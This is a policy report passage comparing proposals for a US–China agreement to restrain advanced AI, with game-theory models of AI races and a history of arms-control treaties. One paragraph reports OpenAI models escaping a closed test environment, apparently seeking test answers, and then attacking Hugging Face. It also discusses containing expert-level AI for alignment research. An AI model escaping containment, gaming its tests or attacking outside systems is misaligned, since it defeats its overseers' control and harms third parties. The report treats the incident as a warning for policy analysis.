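None of the three designs requires the United States and China to trust each other, but they differ in what happens when the two disagree. Under the MIRI draft, a large training run needs the consent of both governments, so neither can proceed alone. Under Plan A, a company can proceed if its own government approves, unless the other government persuades or threatens it into stopping. Under deterrence by sabotage, the other government can only threaten or attack. Someone who thinks most AI research is safe will prefer Plan A to the MIRI draft because it does not let one nervous government block everything, while someone who thinks a single mistake could kill everyone will prefer the MIRI draft.

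The designs also rest on different guesses about how long rivals can cooperate. Alexander expects any agreement to weaken, because arms-control treaties lapse and because chips and methods will improve until a university's computers can train models that now require a giant data centre. A project using the hidden 1.5 percent of chips might also become dangerous after a decade or more. He therefore wants governments to finish what they need to do within a decade or two. Deterrence has no end date, but it lasts only while each state can find and damage the other's projects.

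MIRI and the AI Futures Project disagree mostly about how to use the time. In Plan A, governments allow AI to reach the level of the best human experts and then put it to work on alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade, but he thinks a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, might do it in a few years.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI think this is too risky. The first AIs at that level might not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be harder to control. People would also struggle to tell whether the AIs were really helping. They would rather stop well short of such systems and give human researchers as much time as they need.

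Kokotajlo accepts part of this criticism. He says that anyone who mainly fears regulators will approve a dangerous system should prefer a complete shutdown, which his group calls Plan S. He still favours Plan A, partly because of cheating. A secret project, however slow, can eventually overtake legal research that has stopped, but if legal research continues, governments can adjust its speed to stay ahead. They could not speed it up very much, because a secret project would probably steal some of the legal projects' discoveries.

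The two sides also disagree about whether to share knowledge. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter argued that open research would probably lead someone to a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, and that controlling data centres would then be useless. The commenter wanted to make it a serious crime to spread such knowledge beyond vetted researchers. A Plan A author replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe, but was open to stricter rules if governments would accept them. Another participant pointed out that inspectors from both countries would still learn of any dangerous method, and that each government could then use it in secret despite a ban on publishing.

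Evidence could resolve some of this disagreement. Kokotajlo has said he would move towards supporting a full halt if he became convinced that agreements could last for decades. Evidence that people can contain AI at the level of human experts and get honest safety research from it would strengthen the case for Plan A.

So far the evidence on containment is discouraging. OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment, apparently in search of the answers to their test, and then attacked Hugging Face. Kokotajlo considers this worse than anything his group had predicted for 2026. The models were not in the kind of guarded data centre that Plan A describes, so their escape does not prove that such a data centre would fail. But Plan A's guards would have to contain far more capable systems, in enormous numbers, for years.

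## Does each state gain by racing whatever the other does?

An agreement between the United States and China to hold back on advanced AI would need much less policing if each country preferred to hold back when the other did. Each would then mainly need to be confident that its rival was holding back, whereas a country that would still rather race has to be stopped. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, treats these two cases as different games.

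### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the original story, police question two suspects separately, and each gains by betraying the other. With AI, defecting means rushing to build superintelligence. The table ranks the outcomes for two countries from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with Country A's ranking first in each pair.

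| | B holds back | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A rushes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by holding back. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 1 by holding back. A therefore rushes in either case, and so does B, which leaves both with 2 when they could have had 3. A promise to hold back helps only if breaking it carries a penalty, because A would gain by rushing even if it were certain that B would keep its word.

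The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though each can catch a rabbit alone.

| | B holds back | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A rushes | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The only change is that each country now ranks mutual restraint above winning the race alone. This creates two stable outcomes, called Nash equilibria, in which neither country gains by changing its choice alone. Both countries hold back in one and race in the other.

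A philosophy teacher's forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, argues that a treaty in a stag hunt does not strictly need enforcement once each side is sure the other will comply. Becoming sure is the hard part, and inspections could help with it.

People who think an agreement is hopeless usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. The post quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind" and that breaking out of a treaty would be too easy. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes this position as a prisoner's dilemma and rejects it, partly because racing makes the rival more likely to race. That reason holds only if the rival has not already decided to race.

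Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reason for racing undermines itself. If superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power, a race to build it could start a war between great powers or end with everyone losing control of it. States that put survival first should then prefer to cooperate, but each needs to trust that the others will too.

### A worked example

Carlsmith illustrates the point with invented risks. Suppose a government believes that the chance of human extinction is 50 percent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. Its best choice also depends on how it values the outcomes in which people survive. The scores below are this report's own illustration and do not estimate any real government's preferences.

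In this model, a world order led by the government's own country scores 1, extinction scores 0, and a world order led by the rival scores *r*, which is between 0 and 1. If neither country rushes and humanity survives, the outcome scores (1 + *r*)/2, halfway between the two orders. If both rush, each is equally likely to be first.

| Who rushes | Chance of extinction | Expected score | If *r* = 0.5 | If *r* = 0.05 |
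|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 0.45 × (1 + *r*) | 0.675 | 0.473 |
| Only this country | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the rival | 60% | 0.4 × *r* | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Both | 55% | 0.25 + 0.2 × *r* | 0.35 | 0.26 |

If the rival holds back, the first two rows apply, and holding back is better when 0.45 × (1 + *r*) is more than 0.5, or when *r* is above about 0.11. If the rival rushes, the last two rows apply, and rushing is better because 0.25 + 0.2 × *r* is more than 0.4 × *r* for every possible *r*. If both governments see the situation this way, the game is a stag hunt when *r* is above about 0.11 and a prisoner's dilemma when it is below. Both can hold these beliefs at once, each thinking itself the safer builder, although they cannot both be right.

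In practice a government has to guess what its rival will do. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. With *r* = 0.5, holding back has an expected score of 0.675*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), and rushing has 0.5*p* + 0.35(1 − *p*). Holding back is better when *p* is above 0.15/0.325, or about 46 percent, so it can be the better choice even if the government thinks its rival is slightly more likely to rush.

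How confident a government must be that the other side will hold back depends heavily on how much it fears losing. The required confidence rises to 84 percent at *r* = 0.2 and falls below 25 percent at *r* = 0.8. Carlsmith adds that expectations can be self-fulfilling. If officials on both sides keep saying the other will cheat, each side's confidence may drop below the level at which holding back makes sense, even though both would have preferred restraint.

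### Changing the assumptions

The example assumes that a second racer adds no danger of its own, so joining the race is always the best reply to a rival who is already in it. Carlsmith points out that this assumption may be wrong, because the two countries' safety methods could fail separately. If both countries finish their systems and either system can cause extinction independently, the chance of survival is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent. With *r* = 0.5, the score when both rush then falls to 0.15, below the 0.2 for staying out while the rival rushes. Holding back is now the better choice whatever the rival does, and mutual restraint is the only stable outcome.

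Grace reached a similar result by assuming that one side's safety research partly protects the other. In one version of her model, AI that does not share its makers' goals has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and the rival puts everything into speed. A player still does best by putting everything into safety, even though this gives up all chance of being first, because half the benefit of the safety work carries over to the system the rival builds. The result depends on the rival using the research, which Grace's friends doubted when she discussed it with them.

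Other assumptions favour rushing. A government that sees no risk of extinction scores 1 if it rushes alone, *r* if only the rival does, and (1 + *r*)/2 if both rush or neither does, so it should always rush. It also gains nothing from a treaty, because it considers mutual restraint no better than a race. Carlsmith observes that such a government is harder to deal with than a player in a prisoner's dilemma, who would want an agreement.

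A government can also accept the risk and rush anyway. If it thinks the rival's victory would be nearly as bad as extinction, *r* is close to zero and the government is in a prisoner's dilemma, as in the last column of the table. It would gain from a treaty but gain more by cheating on it.

Carlsmith's percentages are high, and lower ones make restraint harder to justify. If rushing is equally dangerous whoever does it, and going slowly cuts the danger to a fifth, then with *r* = 0.5 holding back is the best reply to a rival's restraint only when rushing carries a risk above about 29 percent. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have publicly put the risk from AI at 10 percent or more. At 10 percent, *r* would have to be above about 0.84, which means the government would have to consider extinction at least six times as bad as defeat. Many people would, but a government at odds with its rival might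 not.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, gives a general rule for when one game becomes the other. A country gains by rushing against a rival that holds back if the extra chance of being first, multiplied by the advantage of being first over being second, is greater than the harm the country expects from rushing. For example, if rushing raises its chance of being first from 50 to 80 percent, the country gains by rushing whenever the expected harm is less than 30 percent of that advantage.

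Abraham and colleagues also let the two countries choose again in each round until one builds AGI. Cooperation then becomes easier, because a country that cheats can expect its rival to race from then on. But that threat works only if there is time to carry it out. As AGI's arrival in the next round approaches certainty, the condition for cooperation returns to that of the single-round game. If this is right, a country's concern for its reputation will restrain it least when superintelligence is close.

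### What rivals know about each other

So far each country has had only two choices. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each team choose how much safety to give up for speed. Teams differ in skill, and each picks a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much each team would hate to see another succeed. It runs from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

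Their most surprising result is that information makes the race more dangerous. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams when the gap in skill between the least and most capable possible teams is twice the advantage a team could gain by abandoning safety altogether.

| What the teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, including their own | 0% | 0% |
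| Only their own skill | 33% | 19% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 23% |

A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it. If all the teams know one another's skill, the leader cuts safety whenever the second team is close behind. A team that knows nothing about its own position has neither reason to take risks. But when skill matters little and enmity is low, making everyone's skill public can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

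Adding teams usually makes things worse. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and no information, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 60 percent. An agreement that covers only the United States and China would leave out other teams that could add to the risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, and notes that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. Few of those projects could afford to compete at the frontier today, but cheaper methods could let more of them do so.

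The result about information does not necessarily count against the inspections that most treaty proposals rely on, because the teams in this model cannot agree to stop and can use what they learn only to adjust their own speed. In a stag hunt, learning that the rival is holding back makes restraint more attractive. The two findings are compatible because learning that a rival has stopped is different from learning how far it has progressed. Ideally, inspectors would confirm that a state has stopped without revealing its progress.

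Later modelling suggests that secrecy has dangers too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh on two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms could go on racing indefinitely if the risk was low, but not if it was high. Hidden capabilities made it harder to keep to a slower pace.

Gan's own model has three competing laboratories, each suffering only part of the harm its speed may cause. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A rule that slowed all three equally would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent. If only one laboratory slows down, the benefit is much smaller, because its rivals slow only part of the way. These figures illustrate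 how a race works but do not confirm that one is under way, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from an AI Futures Project scenario and then set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would race at that speed.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion paper, describes two countries that both gain from mutual restraint, but whose agreement runs out of time sooner the more alike they are. If they are equals, the agreement holds only if the lead a cheating country would need to win decisively is long enough. The dispute over whether AI is a race at all is also about how long that lead must be.

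*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a ban on developing superintelligence would serve each state's own interest. It assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. One case is a winner-takes-all contest between two equally capable states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible. By the paper's formulas, neither state gains by racing while the other holds back once both consider a catastrophe about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. At about 8.9 times, each would hold back even if the other raced.

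The answers differ when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice. It would hold back alone once it considered a catastrophe about 1.4 times as bad as victory is good, because it would probably win anyway. The follower would keep racing until it considered a catastrophe about 3.6 times as bad, because it could hope to overtake a careful leader. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion".

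An experiment with human players, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), gives some support for this account of the follower. Players who fell behind chose unsafe development more often, and players also responded to their rival's earlier choices. However, the risk fell on the individual player, so the experiment cannot show how people behave when they might destroy their rival as well as themselves.

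### What American and Chinese officials believe

In all these models, whether a country gains by racing depends on how dangerous its leaders think rushing is, how much they fear the rival winning, and what they expect the rival to do. People who disagree about the race mostly disagree about these beliefs. The beliefs cannot be derived from the mathematics, but officials' public statements offer some evidence of them.

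In September 2026, President Trump dismissed warnings that AI could cause human extinction when reporters asked about them (Business Standard, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*, 2026). That same week, AI company staff, American lawmakers and the European Union were all calling for limits (Constantin, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, 2026). In a post a few days later, Trump called the warnings part of a "SICK conspiracy" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (The New Daily, *Trump*, 2026).

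His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has been equally clear about the second. In June he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" in AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September he said that if China pulled away, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). In the worked example, Trump's view would mean a risk of extinction at or near zero, and Bessent's would mean an *r* near zero. Either alone makes rushing the best choice whatever China does.

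Bessent took a softer line in November. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition, Bessent says* (2026), he expected talks with China to guard against shared risks and to help keep "human judgment firmly in command of this technology". So the administration accepts that the two countries share some danger. But the steps he described, such as exchanging methods for testing models, are much smaller concessions than slowing down. Officials may also exaggerate their confidence in public to strengthen their position in negotiations, so these statements are only rough evidence of how they would respond to a detailed offer.

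Chinese leaders have talked about the dangers of AI more often in the past two years. Xi Jinping urged China to achieve superiority in AI while also mentioning its risks, according to a state media summary translated by CSET (*At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*, 2025). By July 2026 he was calling AI an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", which Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) treats as an escalation. Later that month he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that governments must keep refining measures to "forestall loss of control". He also promoted open-source AI and called for faster innovation in the same speech (*Full text*, 2026).

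DigiChina's *Forum*, which collects specialists' comments on the speech, shows how hard it is to interpret. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies thinks the speech was the first known time Xi mentioned loss of control specifically in connection with AI. But she is not convinced that Chinese leaders share Western researchers' worries about AI that pursues its own goals. In Chinese policy, "control" can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group sees a real shift in attitude. She says Chinese officials gave the safety of advanced models low priority when their own models lagged, and take it more seriously now that those models are approaching the frontier. She does not know whether action will follow.

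Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see the risk as greater, which would make a ban more attractive to them. They point to open letters, opinion polls, and government safety summits and institutes. But most of their evidence about governments comes from 2023 and 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and Trump's statements suggest the trend has since reversed at the top of the American government. Public concern is still high. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* cites a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly.

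On this evidence, American leaders currently talk as if they would race whatever China did. The model by Roussel and colleagues predicts the opposite for a country with a comfortable lead. China's leaders have said too little to show which game they think they are playing. Even if they prefer mutual restraint, they would have reason to hold back only if they expected the Americans to do so too. If they expect a race, their best choice in the worked example is to join it.

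## Weapons that rival states gave up, limited or kept in secret

Since 1899, rival states have agreed to give up or limit poison gas, battleships, and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, with very mixed results. They are now discussing weapons that choose their own targets.

### Poison gas and battleships

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, France, Germany, Russia and other countries agreed not to use projectiles made to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. No army had a useful gas shell yet, so the countries didn't know how useful the weapon they were giving up would be. The United States refused to sign. Its naval delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, argued that nobody could judge whether a weapon was too cruel before it existed. The agreement included no inspections or penalties and applied only in wars where every country involved had accepted it.

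The 1899 Hague ban on projectiles designed to spread poison gas failed in the first general war between states that had agreed to it. In 1914 French troops used tear gas and Germany fired shells containing irritants. On April 22, 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened nearly 6,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it into the Allied trenches. German officials argued that a cylinder was not a projectile. Britain used gas five months later.

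The chlorine at Ypres opened a gap several miles wide in the Allied line, but the Germans had too few reserves nearby to exploit it. Armies soon issued masks, and gas did not decide the outcome of the war. It killed about 90,000 soldiers, roughly 1 percent of the military dead.

Governments tried again in 1925 with the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of gas but let armies keep stocks of it. Many countries reserved the right to use gas if it was used against them. In the Second World War the European powers held large stocks but did not use them on one another's troops, largely because each expected retaliation. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China, both against armies that could not retaliate in kind.

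The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, which admirals considered vital and which were then the main measure of naval power. The United States, Britain and Japan were all building more of them than they could comfortably afford. The treaty limited total battleship tonnage in a ratio of 5 each for the United States and Britain, 3 for Japan, and 1.75 each for France and Italy. American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams during the talks and knew that Japan would accept this ratio. The parties also stopped building new battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and the three largest navies scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships.

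The treaty did not provide for inspectors. A battleship takes years to build in a large shipyard, so rivals could count the ships, but they could not easily check how much the ships weighed. Japan declared one class of cruisers at 8,500 tons each when they were considerably heavier. The treaty also capped the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies competed by building more of them until a second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited cruiser building too.

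Many Japanese officers found the ratio humiliating. An ultranationalist shot Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi a few months after his government accepted the London terms, and Hamaguchi later died of the wound. In 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it was leaving. The year after the limits lapsed, it secretly began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the old maximum size.

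The Washington limits lasted about 14 years. There was some cheating, but they ended mainly through open withdrawal. The limits suited all the parties while each preferred saving money to winning a naval race, but they could not satisfy a Japanese government that wanted an empire in Asia and saw the ratio as an obstacle.

### Countries that did without the bomb

Most countries that have thought about building nuclear weapons do not have them. In his Verfassungsblog essay, Matthijs Maas estimates that states began or considered about 31 to 38 programmes and says they abandoned the majority. This is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems, because considering a bomb can involve very little. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored the idea. Only about 17 of them launched a weapons programme, or 16 according to another summary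 of the paper, and ten acquired usable weapons. Roughly half of the 31 therefore never had a programme to give up. Outsiders ended some of the other countries' programmes by force, as in Iraq.

Even so, experts at the time expected far more countries to build the bomb. In Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the funder Longview Philanthropy, writes that President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. After India's test in 1974, the CIA listed ten more countries with the means and motive to follow. Since then, only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have built nuclear weapons, and South Africa dismantled its six warheads. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and about two dozen others keep some of the capability to make them.

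Robichaud gives several reasons why more states did not acquire nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union protected allies on condition that they did not acquire them. Supplier countries restricted exports of nuclear equipment, and states that cheated risked sanctions or attack. Over time, most governments also came to think that respectable countries did not acquire nuclear weapons. He thinks this norm may have mattered most, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the other pressures, because a government that fears sanctions will also say it is acting on principle.

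Protection by an ally explains why some states stopped seeking nuclear weapons despite facing dangerous rivals. South Korea faced North Korea and its Chinese ally in the 1970s, and Taiwan faced a nuclear-armed China. Both began work towards a bomb but stopped under heavy American pressure, since they relied on the United States for their defence. Like the Amish, they went without weapons that someone else kept.

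Argentina and Brazil were regional rivals that both enriched uranium and had stayed outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1991, after civilian governments had replaced military ones, they set up a joint agency that let each country's inspectors check the other's plants. This is an encouraging example of rivals giving up a weapon together, but neither had built a bomb or faced an enemy that had one, and by then neither seriously feared an invasion by the other.

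Giving up weapons can look unwise afterwards, as it did in Ukraine. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited some of its nuclear weapons and, like Belarus and Kazakhstan, handed them over in return for aid and security assurances. Russia, which had given some of those assurances, seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Ukraine never had a ready deterrent, because Moscow had kept control of the launch codes, but it gave up material and expertise it might have used to build one. Other governments have good reason to consider Ukraine's experience when they are asked to give up a strategic technology in exchange for promises.

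The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 placed most of the burden on countries without the bomb. They promised not to acquire it, while the recognised nuclear powers promised only to negotiate towards disarmament, with no deadline. Under the basic inspection agreements, the International Atomic Energy Agency checked only the sites and materials that a country declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret programme. About 140 countries have since accepted stricter inspections, but Robichaud still thinks a country that cheated carefully and patiently would probably succeed. On his account, the bomb has spread slowly, largely because most governments decided they did not want it.

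### The secret Soviet germ programme

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons whatever other countries did. Large American trials over the Pacific had suggested that the weapons could work, but officials doubted that the country needed them. An army cannot easily control a disease or rely on it to act quickly, and the United States could answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Officials also feared that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

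The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, turned this unilateral decision into an international ban on developing, making or storing such weapons. It did not set up a body of inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations (UN) Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that presented itself as civilian and also did ordinary pharmaceutical work. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases.

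In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. The West learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

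Nixon's example did not persuade Soviet leaders. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, later said he had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. If Soviet leaders preferred mutual restraint, as in a stag hunt, that belief alone could have led them to cheat, but they may never have wanted that. Either way, they risked cheating for a weapon that they needed much less than their nuclear missiles, which suggests that a ban nobody can check is unsafe even when the weapon has little military value.

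Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss determined cheats and expose the secrets of drug companies and American defence laboratories. The convention still has no inspection body.

### Destroying the chemical stockpiles

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, gave its members a way to check one another. Countries had to declare their stocks and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched. Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have peaceful uses. Any member can request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, though none has ever done so.

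Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, most of which belonged to Russia or the United States. Russia finished destroying its declared stocks in 2017, and the United States destroyed its last chemical munitions in July 2023. Both missed their original deadlines by many years. No other agreement has eliminated such a large stock of working weapons held by military rivals.

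The two countries could give up chemical weapons without losing much, because each had nuclear weapons and expected the other's soldiers to have masks and protective suits. Gas remained more useful against people without protection. Iraq had used it to considerable effect against Iranian troops in the 1980s, and Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria broke the convention most openly. After a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in 2013, Syria joined the convention and surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later found that Assad's forces had used sarin again in 2017 and had dropped chlorine on several towns.

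Britain also accused Russia of using Novichok, a nerve agent that Russia had never declared, to poison the former spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed the identity of the poison. An assassin needs very little of it, so inspectors who can oversee the destruction of thousands of tonnes may still miss enough to kill. How well inspections could limit AI depends heavily on whether a dangerous project would need a huge stock of chips or only the few that inspectors missed.

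Despite the Soviet record of cheating on biological weapons, Russia destroyed its declared chemical weapons under international inspection. Russia's government and its relations with the United States had changed by then, so inspections don't fully explain why it did so, but they did let other countries see the destruction for themselves.

### Nuclear limits from 1972 to 2026

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits on their nuclear weapons for more than half a century, but never came close to giving them up. Their first agreement, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers, which each side could count from satellites. It did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry, so both sides fitted more to each missile, and competition moved to what the agreement had left out, as it had with cruisers in the 1920s.

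Later treaties closed some of these gaps. Under a treaty signed in 1987, the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. They kept submarine- and aircraft-launched missiles that could reach many of the same targets. The treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile.

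The last treaty, New START, took effect in 2011. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed launchers, meaning long-range missiles and bombers. It also capped deployed and spare launchers together at 800, to make it harder for either side to expand suddenly. The countries could conduct 18 inspections a year and exchanged data twice a year, according to SAN's *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*

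Inspectors stopped travelling in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty over American support for Ukraine and stopped sharing data. The limits still roughly held. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that American officials saw no large Russian breach, though they thought Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for part of 2024. Without inspections, the officials relied on satellites and other intelligence. They could do this because the weapons were large and familiar and they had decades of experience.

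New START expired on February 5, 2026. President Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year, and President Trump had said this sounded like a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. A few days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did.

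Both countries had kept the means to expand. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that both arsenals could nearly double if each country loaded every missile and bomber fully, although it thinks this very unlikely. The United States could expand fastest by putting as many as 800 weapons on its bombers, many within days or weeks. Loading more warheads onto submarines would take many months, because each boat would have to return to port. An AI agreement that let countries keep accumulating chips would leave a similar reserve, as Tom Davidson warns in his criticism of Plan A. But idle chips might be ready for use much sooner than submarines could be loaded.

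The United States now sees China as the main obstacle to a new treaty. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that the Pentagon puts China's stockpile at a little over 600 warheads and expects it to reach 1,000 by 2030. China has never accepted limits on its long-range nuclear forces. In February its disarmament ambassador said that it would not join talks at this stage and that the United States and Russia should make cuts first. Japan's officers made a similar complaint about the naval ratio, since any limit based on existing forces keeps the weaker country weaker. China could raise the same objection if American negotiators asked it to freeze its compute while the United States held far more.

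Trump, Putin and Xi discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. They declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they set no timetable, and Putin said the declaration would not force any country to comply. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), points out that the three countries, with Britain and France, have had a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without agreeing to any cuts, and they are still not negotiating.

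### The Iran deal

In 2015 Iran accepted some of the most demanding inspections any country has agreed to without first losing a war. It removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and gave up nearly all its enriched uranium. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. In exchange, the United States, the European Union and the UN lifted many of their sanctions.

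Iran accepted limits in exchange for money, while its rivals kept their weapons. The trade worked for about three years, and the IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Trump still withdrew in 2018 and restored American sanctions, arguing that the limits would expire too soon and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles. A year later Iran began to exceed the limits openly, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent purity, not far below the 90 percent usual for weapons.

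Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the last terms of the deal lapsed that October. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that attackers hit nuclear sites again in the war that began in February 2026. The IAEA has been unable to visit the most important sites since the June 2025 strikes. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran has also kept inspectors out of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared in 2025.

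Western governments and Iran blame each other. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at an IAEA meeting in November (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that the accusation confused cause and effect and blamed the victim, according to Iran's state broadcaster (Press TV, 2026, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*). Iran's government has obvious reasons to hide its programme, but a country that expects more bombing also has a reason not to show inspectors what survived.

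The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, so they may have delayed an Iranian bomb. They also left outsiders knowing less about the programme than they had under the deal. Plans to enforce AI restraint by threatening data centres could also leave outsiders knowing less, since the target of an attack would probably hide whatever it rebuilt.

### Drafting rules for autonomous weapons

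The most recent attempt concerns lethal autonomous weapons. On November 21, 2026, the 128 members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed that a group of experts would draft international rules in 2027 and 2028. They left open whether the rules would be legally binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the convention works by consensus, so the United States and Russia could block a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary standards, while Russia objected to the procedure and argued that existing laws of war were enough.

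The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support a binding agreement or are open to negotiating one. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that governments had not agreed to negotiate binding rules at once. Both reactions are reasonable, because governments will at last work on a text after more than ten years of discussion, but the consensus rule still lets any major military power weaken or refuse it.

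The same convention produced a binding ban on blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had used them widely. Armies could do without lasers designed to blind people and still use other lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. Drones that find their own targets are more useful than blinding lasers. Russia and Ukraine already use them, and a drone that needs no radio link to a pilot keeps working when the enemy jams the signal.

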